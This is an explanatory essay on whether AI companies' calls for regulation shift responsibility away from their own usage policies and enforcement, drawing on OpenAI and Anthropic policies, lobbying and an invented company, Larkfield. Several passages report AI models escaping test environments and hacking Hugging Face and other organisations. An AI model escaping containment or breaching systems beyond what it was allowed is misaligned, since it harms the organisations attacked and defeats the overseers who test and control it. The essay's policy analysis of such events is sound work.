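# Do AI developers' calls for regulation shift responsibility away from their own usage policies?

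## Usage policies, calls for regulation, and what shifting responsibility means

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), write and enforce their own rules on how people may use those models, and they also ask governments to regulate AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so before a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Lehane argued that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

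Critics suspect that AI developers' calls for regulation let them hand over work they ought to do themselves. The companies reply that a careful firm acting alone loses customers to a careless one, so only a law can make them all careful. Others think elected governments should set the limits on AI however well or badly the companies behave. Some of the disagreement arises because "regulation" and "responsibility" can each mean several things.

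### What a usage policy forbids, and who writes it

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a developer's published set of rules on what customers may not do with its models. Customers accept it along with the terms of service, which makes it part of a contract.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans everyone from using Claude to design weapons, attack power grids, write malware, sexualise children, run fake news outlets, track people without their consent or engage in erotic chat. It also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It allows other uses on conditions. A business that uses Claude to screen job applicants or recommend medical treatment must have a qualified person review the result, and must tell the people affected that AI played a part.

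The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on November 20 covers much of the same ground as Anthropic's policy, but the differences show how much each developer decides for itself. OpenAI prohibits real-money gambling. It allows police and intelligence work that it has reviewed and approved, while Anthropic forbids using its models for decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence anyone. However, Anthropic reserves the right to write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers.

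No outside body approves developers' usage policies. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the 30 explicitly mentioned disinformation and only seven explicitly mentioned weapons, though a general ban on illegal use could cover weapons too. In a shorter post under the same title, Klyman points out that a company in a restricted industry may negotiate a private contract allowing what the public policy forbids, and that regulators may never learn of it.

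### From the automatic filter to the police referral

Enforcement is everything a developer does to uphold its usage policy, including steps it takes before anyone has broken a rule. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that stop an answer as the model produces it. Anthropic notes that being blocked this way does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy, and it lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted filters.

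*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI finds and reviews possible violations. Software scans conversations using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), blocklists of forbidden terms, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because a murder scene in a novel can trigger the same flag as a real plan to kill someone. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer study. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, uses human reviewers when its automated review is inconclusive, and its employees need a manager's approval to see the text.

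In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI says it usually starts with a warning or a blocked reply and bans users only for "egregious behavior". For violence, it disables the account, bans any others the same person holds, and tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal.

In a small number of cases, investigators grade the risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on the hard ones. If they see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI says it keeps this criterion flexible because someone planning an attack may never type out the target, the means and the date. Separately, OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities.

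All of this depends on the developer seeing what users do. If a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied published the weights of their main models.

The contract also places firm obligations on the customer but leaves the developer mostly with options. Anthropic, for example, "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. The commitment on child abuse is firmer, because both companies say they will report it. But in general, a company accused of giving up its responsibility for policing misuse took on that task voluntarily, and its own contract would let it neglect the work. Courts would have to decide whether negligence law also obliges it to act.

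### How a safety framework differs

A usage policy sets rules for customers, while a safety framework describes the safeguards a developer will apply as its own models become more dangerous. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protection against theft and misuse as a model approaches the threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

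In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this assessment on internal tests, not on anything a customer had done.

Safety frameworks and usage policies overlap in places, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens serves both, but they differ more in legal standing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Usage policies had much less legal backing when Klyman surveyed the law in 2024. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose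 them but did not require anyone to enforce them. China went further and required providers to act against illegal use.

### What companies ask for when they ask for regulation

A call for regulation is a developer's public statement asking for binding rules, as distinct from a request for public money or help. In June 2026, for example, Altman went to Washington to seek more funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing and to argue against requiring developers to get approval before a release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Neither request was a call for regulation in this sense.

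The mildest calls for regulation are for laws that make developers publish their safety plans. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for more specific rules, so the company settled on disclosure as a way to gather evidence.

By June 2026, when that essay appeared, Amodei thought disclosure was too weak and asked for testing that could block a release. His proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any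 system that failed. OpenAI's September proposal, as The Star summarised it, included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. None of these measures alone would let an official block a release.

A company can also ask for pre-emption, a national law that stops states from making their own rules on the same subject. OpenAI did so in March 2025, when 741 AI bills were pending in the states, according to Fortune (2025). It proposed replacing them with a voluntary framework that would set no rules. Pre-emption on those terms would reduce regulation, and it counts as a call for regulation only because it requires a binding law. OpenAI later favoured what Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called "reverse federalism", in which state laws converge first and a national standard follows.

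Other calls for regulation concern who can sue developers. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would instead make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

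Finally, a company may call for regulation that imposes duties on others. One of four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 would set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Anthropic has long supported export controls on advanced chips, which apply to the firms that sell them.

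### Duty, blame and liability

Responsibility for misuse consists of the duty to prevent harm, the blame when it happens, and the legal liability to pay for it. A party can bear one of these without the others.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells a chatbot. A man uses it to plan an attack. Larkfield's filter flags the conversation, a reviewer reads it and closes the case, and a week later the man injures forty people. Larkfield had taken on the duty of spotting users like him, and now the newspapers blame the company and the victims sue it.

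Suppose the legislature makes every developer forward flagged threats to a police unit, whose officers decide what to do. The duty to judge threats has moved to the police. But if another attack follows, the press may well keep naming Larkfield, and the new law doesn't stop the victims from suing the company.

Or suppose the law stays as it is, and Larkfield's chief executive tells a televised hearing that the company has been asking for a national reporting standard for two years. Columnists then criticize the legislators. This shifts some of the blame, but the reviewers still have the same job and the lawsuits continue.

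Or suppose the legislature bars suits against any developer that published a safety report and was not reckless. Larkfield still reviews accounts and the public still thinks it failed, but the injured now pay their own hospital bills.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, relied on the same distinction at a 2024 conference that Pringle (2024) covered in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to 'oil companies'*. Leahy argued that solving climate change is not the job of oil companies, and that governments should stop them from causing it, "or at least make them pay to clean it up". He thus gives the duty to governments and leaves open that the companies should pay.

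Usage policies also shift responsibility, before lawmakers act. Klyman's post describes them as a way for developers to shield themselves from liability for misuse, and Anthropic holds customers responsible for the actions of the AI agents they build.

### Four tests

A call to regulate a risk replaces a company's own rules on that risk if the company loosens them or delays them until a law passes, and complements them if the company keeps or tightens them. Four questions help to tell which has happened.

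1. Did the company's own rule change after the call? Enforcement counts here along with wording, because a ban can stay on the page while the company cuts the staff who check for violations. An unchanged rule is the awkward case. It may mean that the company held firm, or that it put off an improvement until a law arrived.

2. Does the call concern the same risk? Amodei's four risks overlap with Anthropic's usage policy on hacking and biological weapons. They have little to do with harassment, or with a teenager in distress. A law on the first set cannot take over the company's work on the second, although talking about it may draw attention away.

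3. Could the company have taken the step cheaply by itself? Holding back a strong model while rivals sell theirs is expensive, and there the plea that no firm can act alone has real force. Hiring more reviewers or lowering the bar for calling the police costs far less. If a company waits for a law before doing something of that sort, competition is a poor excuse.

4. Would the proposed law bind the company that asks for it? Standards for auditors bind auditors. A safety-plan law does bind the developer, though it may demand only what the developer already does. When OpenAI (2026) published a document in May matching its practices to Californian and European requirements, it noted that some of its internal practices already went beyond them. A law set at or below a company's existing practice mainly constrains its less careful rivals. It still gives the company something to lose, since dropping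 a practice the law requires becomes an offence where it used to be an edit.

If a company loosens its policy two months after calling for a law, the timing alone is weak evidence that the call led to the change. Developers revise these documents so frequently that a revision will often closely follow a call by chance. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies lists 14 updates between February 2021 and October 2026. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety framework between February and May 2026, by the dates in METR's *Published company policies*.

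Something else may also have caused both the call for regulation and the change in a company's own policies. In September 2026 the trade site Forkast linked OpenAI's support for state rules to an earlier incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An incident like that gives a company reason to tighten its own controls and ask for a law in the same month, so the tightening would not show what effect the call had. Conversely, if a rival releases a model with weaker filters and starts taking customers, a company might relax its own filters and also ask Congress to bind everyone. An observer would conclude that the company had substituted the call for stricter filters, when it would have loosened them anyway.

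Better evidence would be a company naming a specific step it is delaying until a law passes, or a rival under the same pressure that changed its rules in the same way without calling for regulation.

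## The case that calls for regulation shift responsibility

Critics seldom have evidence that direct. Their argument starts from what a company gains by asking for a law, whatever it meant by asking.

In asking for a national reporting standard, Larkfield's chief executive attributes the attack that injured forty people to a gap in the law. Staff may have had to guess when to phone the police because no statute specified it, but no statute prevented them from phoning either, and the discussion no longer covers why the reviewer closed the case.

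The blame then drifts towards the legislators, as it did after the televised hearing, and the slower they are, the worse they look.

Calling for regulation is also cheaper than hiring more reviewers voluntarily. Suppose extra reviewers would cost Larkfield $10 million a year, and a law requiring them has a one-in-ten chance of taking effect this year. Hiring them now costs $10 million, while asking for the law has an expected cost this year of $1 million, plus the cost of a trip to Washington. Until the law takes effect, Larkfield goes on selling the same chatbot with the same number of people checking it. If the law does pass, Larkfield's rivals have to hire reviewers too.

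Calls for regulation can shift responsibility even if the chief executive sincerely wants the law and is right that the country needs it. The critics need only show that the company treats asking for a law as a partial substitute for having its own rule.

### The open letter on cyberattacks

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies published an open letter warning that AI would soon make cyberattacks far more common and more sophisticated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed it. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) also lists Google, the security firm CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard as signatories.

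The letter came out at an awkward time, a day after OpenAI conceded in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its own models from hacking Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations, including Hugging Face, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*.

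*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a signed letter on OpenAI's website, sets out tasks for four groups. The first is "every organization", such as a hospital or water company, which should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its worst weaknesses, and be stricter about the software it buys. Security firms should keep testing their defences against the strongest AI models and help the operators of essential services install better tools. Governments should fund cyber defence, share intelligence about threats, coordinate the response to attacks, and widen the programmes that give trusted defenders access to capable models. Developers of the most advanced AI come last. They should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, make AI agents traceable, and privately report the flaws they find.

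The signatories wanted public money and coordination but proposed no binding rules for themselves. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that they made no commitments and set no deadlines. The developers' own list also includes nothing about tightening usage policies, banning attackers faster, or withholding a model that is too good at hacking. The letter is therefore not a call for regulation, but it does shift responsibility. After such a public warning, a hospital that failed to patch its systems will look careless if someone attacks it, even if the attacker used a signatory's model.

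The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen replied the same day with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. In it, JB Branch, who directs the group's work on federal AI governance, accused the companies of releasing powerful systems and fighting regulation, only to "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking". Branch argued that a threat serious enough to require urgent government action also requires binding rules and independent oversight of the companies. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* also reported Branch's warning that the plan would further enrich Silicon Valley. That seems likely, since several signatories sell the models, cloud services and security tools that the public money would buy.

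Branch had made a related complaint after the Hugging Face hack, when Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary AI safety alliance. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, Branch called it an illusion that such initiatives could replace government action.

The signatories could answer that capable models are spreading around the world, so an attacker whom Anthropic bans can run someone else's model, and hospitals need help whatever Anthropic does. For attacks of that kind, it makes sense to ask for money first. But the breaches that preceded the letter involved developers' own models during their own tests. Branch's point holds for those breaches, because a hospital's patching schedule doesn't affect whether OpenAI can contain a model.

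Branch's argument is weaker where it treats the signatories as a bloc. In June, Amodei had already asked for tests that could block Anthropic's own releases. Branch's description fits OpenAI better, since Altman argued against mandatory approval that month. But OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements a few weeks after the letter.

### Ethics washing and the uses of safety research

Academic critics have made versions of this charge for years. From about 2016, companies published principles for responsible AI, and sceptics suspected that these served to keep regulation weak or prevent it altogether. They called this ethics washing, after greenwashing. De Laat (2021) tried to check this in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* by searching the web for what 24 AI companies had done about their principles and what they thought of regulation.

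About ten of the 24 companies had publicly said that AI urgently needed government regulation on top of self-regulation, mostly for high-risk uses. Only about three, all among the largest, had taken valuable steps to put their principles into practice, chiefly by building and giving away software tools. De Laat concluded that those three were not merely ethics washing. Most of the companies that called for regulation therefore cannot have been among the three that took such steps. This seems to fit the pattern critics describe, but it is weak evidence because nothing indicates that those companies would have done more if they had not called for regulation. The study also predates ChatGPT, and de Laat left out OpenAI because it had only just gone commercial.

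Critics have since turned this suspicion from ethical principles to safety research. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that the makers of file-sharing programs designed their code to avoid copyright law. Wu contrasted such avoidance with efforts to change the law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can also change the law or prevent new laws.

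Their clearest example concerns evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add a particular safeguard if a model has a particular ability, but when someone proposes a binding rule, they describe the science as too young. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 reply to a request for comment. Amodei gave the "nascency" of the field as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early when California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make the largest developers document and review their most advanced models. Money then goes into improving the tests, the voluntary promises look more scientific, and legislation can be delayed further. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly describes how government testing had come to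 follow the industry's lead before large parts of the industry fought the bill.

Yew and Judge argue that a test can protect people and also persuade legislators to hold off on regulation. Their evidence is what companies wrote, which shows that companies used tests to argue for delay, but not that the argument changed any legislator's vote. Amodei had dropped that argument by June 2026, but a critic can fairly reply that the industry went two years without binding tests.

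Yew and Judge describe nearly the reverse of what happens at Larkfield. In their account, a company uses its voluntary safeguards to fend off a law, whereas Larkfield uses talk of a law to avoid improving its safeguards. A company could do both by telling legislators that its own framework makes a strict law unnecessary for now, then telling the public after an accident that it has been waiting for the legislators. To show that a company does this, a critic would have to find it saying both things about the same risk. Yew and Judge document what companies said to legislators and regulators, but do not settle whether those companies also told the public they were waiting for a law.

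### Who shapes the law that arrives

If the law does come, the critics' next worry is regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a harmful law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is a law that companies wanted but that does not harm the public interest.

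Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from academia, government and civil society. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and away from others, or supply the default ways of measuring them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy aimed at legislators, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information that governments lack. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to people of high status. The experts mostly feared that the United States would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals and neglected others.

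Agenda-setting is the finding most relevant to calls for regulation, because such a call is an attempt to set an agenda. But the seventeen interviews show only what informed outsiders believe, and Wei and colleagues asked them about influence in general. An expert who thinks companies steer the conversation may have in mind a company that asks for a particular kind of regulation or one that opposes regulation altogether.

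News coverage suggests that companies still often oppose regulation outright. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 capture mechanisms, checked 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. None of these is a call for regulation. The study did not aim to measure how often capture occurs, so its counts can't rank tactics across the industry, but they give little reason to think that companies mainly avoid rules by calling for regulation.

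An older theory, from the economist George Stigler, does give a reason to be suspicious when companies ask for rules. Established firms may welcome strict requirements such as licences because newcomers can't afford to meet them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI from the deregulatory side, arguing that new technology laws tend to entrench the big companies and that the ordinary law of injury, contract and fraud can already deal with most of what AI does. If so, Larkfield's chief executive was wrong to speak of a gap, since the forty injured people could sue under existing law. People who want far more regulation than Dickinson does can still use that point.

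### Catastrophe and present harm

Critics also object to which problems companies choose to talk about. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical publications have set the order in which governments tackle AI's problems, so that addiction and the loss of human skills get overlooked. On this view, a company that asks for a law on biological weapons both postpones work on that risk and draws attention away from teenagers who can't stop talking to its chatbot, a problem it could do something about this week.

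The charge fits Amodei's four risks, which are all large-scale. It doesn't fit the August letter, which concerned something already under way, since Axios reported an attack on American water systems in which the hackers had apparently used an AI-generated script. It also doesn't fit Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill on harm to children. The charge assumes that public fear of one danger uses up the attention available for another. That could be true, but people who hear about AI and weapons might instead become more willing to regulate chatbots for children. The parallel that *Brainrot* draws with regulatory capture doesn't show which is right.

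### What experiments have tested

The critics' argument depends on the public blaming a company less if it has called for regulation. Nobody appears to have tested this in an experiment. The closest research is on how companies' voluntary steps affect how much regulation people want.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when firms joined voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms restrain their own behaviour without being legally required to. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so an industry-wide alliance like the one after the Hugging Face hack is more likely to reduce demand for regulation than any single company's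 policy.

This may cause delays. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, sets out a mathematical model in which firms can regulate themselves, activists can boycott them and a government can step in. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

These results support Yew and Judge more than they support the case against Larkfield. People want less law when a firm acts voluntarily, but a firm that calls for regulation is asking them to want more, and could easily have the opposite effect. People might forgive the company and still press harder for regulation, or they might think that a company so aware of the danger should have done something about it.

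A direct test would not be hard to design. Participants would all read the same account of a misused chatbot. One group would then read that the company had called for a law, another that it had changed its own rules, and a third would read nothing more. Researchers would ask them all who was at fault and who should pay the victims. If the call for a law reduced blame about as much as the change of rules did, the critics would have good evidence that companies can reduce their blame by calling for regulation without changing their own rules.

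### Where the argument falls short

Even if the critics are right about every company's motives, that doesn't show that any company now checks fewer accounts or bans fewer users. Larkfield, for example, might call for a law and also hire fifty reviewers, both to repair its reputation. None of the academic work above compares a developer's enforcement before and after its call for regulation.

Calling for regulation can also add to a company's legal risk. A chief executive who tells a Senate hearing that the company's product could help someone plan a massacre has put on record that the company knew of the danger. Negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a lawyer for the injured can use the testimony as evidence.

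Companies also have a legitimate reason to help write the rules, since they understand the technology better than legislators do. In Semafor's *AI titans influencing regulation*, a defender of the industry's role called it "a dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at a distance. Wei and colleagues more mildly support some industry participation, especially where it gives regulators expertise they lack.

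The strength of the critics' case also depends on what the proposed law would do. OpenAI's support for a liability shield in Illinois fits their case because the shield would reduce what the company might owe, whereas Amodei's proposal fits it badly because it would bind Anthropic too. Whether a law falls on the developer or on its customers also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a developer that builds a general-purpose system, and specialist firms that put it to particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can leave the technology less safe than no standard at all, probably because the developer does less once it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Suitable standards on both the developer and the specialists made the technology safer and improved its performance.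 A developer that asks governments to regulate only the uses of AI therefore deserves more suspicion than one that asks them to regulate its models.

A sceptic can still say that a company risks little by asking for a strict law it expects never to pass, but the risk depends on what the company does as a bill moves forward. If Larkfield's lobbying raised the chance of its reporting law from one in ten to one in two, the company's expected cost this year would rise from $1 million to $5 million. A company that only wanted credit for asking would have good reason to lobby less well before the chance got that high.

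## The case that companies need laws because they cannot act alone

A company can lobby hard for a strict law and still not meet its requirements until it passes. Critics see this as bad faith. The companies blame competition, arguing that everyone would gain if they all took more care, but that whoever goes first would lose business to the rest.

AI developers face a collective action problem. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and several co-authors used this idea to explain why developers might cut corners on safety. All of them would do better by cooperating, they wrote, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) quotes their definition and adds that each lab may think itself more careful than its rivals, which gives it another reason to keep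 going. Appeals to conscience do little to solve this problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

Perhaps some labs didn't want to slow down. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he rejected the common picture of a race in which everyone wishes they could. If some developers are racing by choice, a law would slow them against their will, and the companies asking for it should expect those developers to lobby against it.

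### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

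The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

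The signatories wanted governments to have the means to make a binding rule later but did not ask for the rule itself, so this was not strictly a call for regulation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought this far too mild. He complained about the words "may need" and doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system.

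The statement is decent evidence that the problem is real, because senior people at rival companies described it in the same way and have little reason to make excuses for one another. But they all have some reason to prefer an explanation that makes the federal government responsible for the remedy. One signatory at OpenAI praised the letter for asking the government to do something "not possible for the labs to do on their own". Yet Axios noted that OpenAI had already paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, so a lab can evidently stop alone for a while. The signatories fear a pause long enough for rivals to overtake them.

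### Why Amodei moved beyond disclosure

Seven weeks before the statement, Amodei had made his own case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had settled for disclosure at first because the dangers were still unclear, and he connects that choice with two older worries about regulation. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

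Anthropic had learned a similar lesson from its own safety framework. Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks may not be on the list. Because a statute is harder to revise than a company's own list, Anthropic backed measures that kept later choices open, such as disclosure laws, export controls on chips, and the collection of data on AI's effect on jobs.

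Amodei changed his view of what regulation was needed because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios, the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Amodei took this as proof that AI had become a matter of national security. He expected biological risks to follow and thought policy was at least a year behind, so he began calling for aviation-style testing and a government power to block releases. He would limit that power to his four risks and protect companies from political favouritism. If AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects to ask for stricter rules.

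Amodei hardly mentions commercial rivalry in this argument. The case for testing would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors, just as a country with a single aircraft maker would still want to inspect its planes. His call for regulation is harder to dismiss as an excuse because he doesn't claim that competition prevents Anthropic from testing its own models.

Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Rivals matter more in the plan he then proposed that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever other companies did. But limiting how fast models improve would take an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually one with authoritarian governments too. Amodei therefore applies the collective action argument to the pace of development, not to safety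 work in general.

### What Anthropic's testing proposal would require

Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework* with the June essay to set out the testing regime in detail. The regime would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly answer this charge because they spare small firms, but a challenger would have to comply in full just as it became a serious rival.

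Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of their models. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious safety incident. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted report and publish a review of it. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

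The power to block releases is the least settled part. Amodei writes in the essay that the government should block unsafe models, but Anthropic's framework only offers "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could step in only if the developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger, and it might have to sue first. These limits guard against political abuse, but they make the government dependent on private evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet.

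In its own blueprint, published eight days earlier, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab, and it proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Such a law would make every company pay for testing, but it would not fully solve the collective action problem, because a company that held back a model after a bad result could still lose customers to one that ignored a similar result.

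### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, is considering strict screening. The company would check every customer's identity and block any conversation that looks like planning for violence, including many conversations with novelists. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

If Larkfield screens alone, it loses 10 because customers leave for less fussy chatbots. If a law makes every company screen, it loses only 2, from people who give up on chatbots altogether. Either way, it saves 3 in lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the public avoids 12 in harm. Larkfield therefore ends up 7 worse off if it screens alone and 1 better off under the law, so it can sincerely lobby for the law and still not screen on its own. A promise among the companies might not hold either, since any one of them could win customers by quietly breaking it.

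The public's gain of 12 is larger than Larkfield's loss of 7, but none of it reaches Larkfield. (If Larkfield acts alone, the public probably gains less than 12, because some of the dangerous users leave for rivals too.)

Under a second, cheaper measure, a colleague rereads every case involving violence after a reviewer closes it. This costs 1, because customers never notice it, and saves 2, so Larkfield gains 1 by starting today, whatever its rivals do. If Larkfield says it is waiting for a law before starting second readings, competition can't be the reason.

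Now suppose the legislature passes a liability shield that cuts Larkfield's saving from screening from 3 to 0.5. If the saving from second readings shrinks in proportion, from 2 to about 0.3, it no longer covers their cost of 1, and Larkfield drops them unless the law requires them. Larkfield also stops wanting the screening law, which would now leave it 1.5 worse off.

| Measure | Cost to Larkfield | Saving to Larkfield | Net result |
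|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screening, alone | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Strict screening, required of all | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Second readings, alone | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Strict screening, required of all, with a liability shield | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Second readings, alone, with a liability shield | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The last row depends on how much of the saving comes from avoiding lawsuits. A shield doesn't stop newspapers from blaming Larkfield, so if more than half of the saving of 2 comes from protecting its reputation, second readings still save more than they cost. Anthropic's position on liability is consistent with wanting to keep its incentives, since the June framework would give no immunity for compliance. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from November in which Amodei repeated the point.

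The law also has to cover enough of Larkfield's rivals. Suppose the cost of screening rises evenly from 2 to 10 as the share of rivals outside the law grows from none to all. Once more than an eighth of them are outside it, the cost passes 3 and Larkfield is better off without the law. This is a reason to prefer national laws to state ones, and also why a national law may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

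### Which safeguards cost customers

Larkfield's loss of 10 is made up, and real figures are hard to find. Customers will probably notice identity checks, filters that refuse legitimate requests, and a model that is never released. They are much less likely to notice whether the company has fifty reviewers or a hundred, so although extra reviewers cost money, they give users no obvious reason to switch chatbots.

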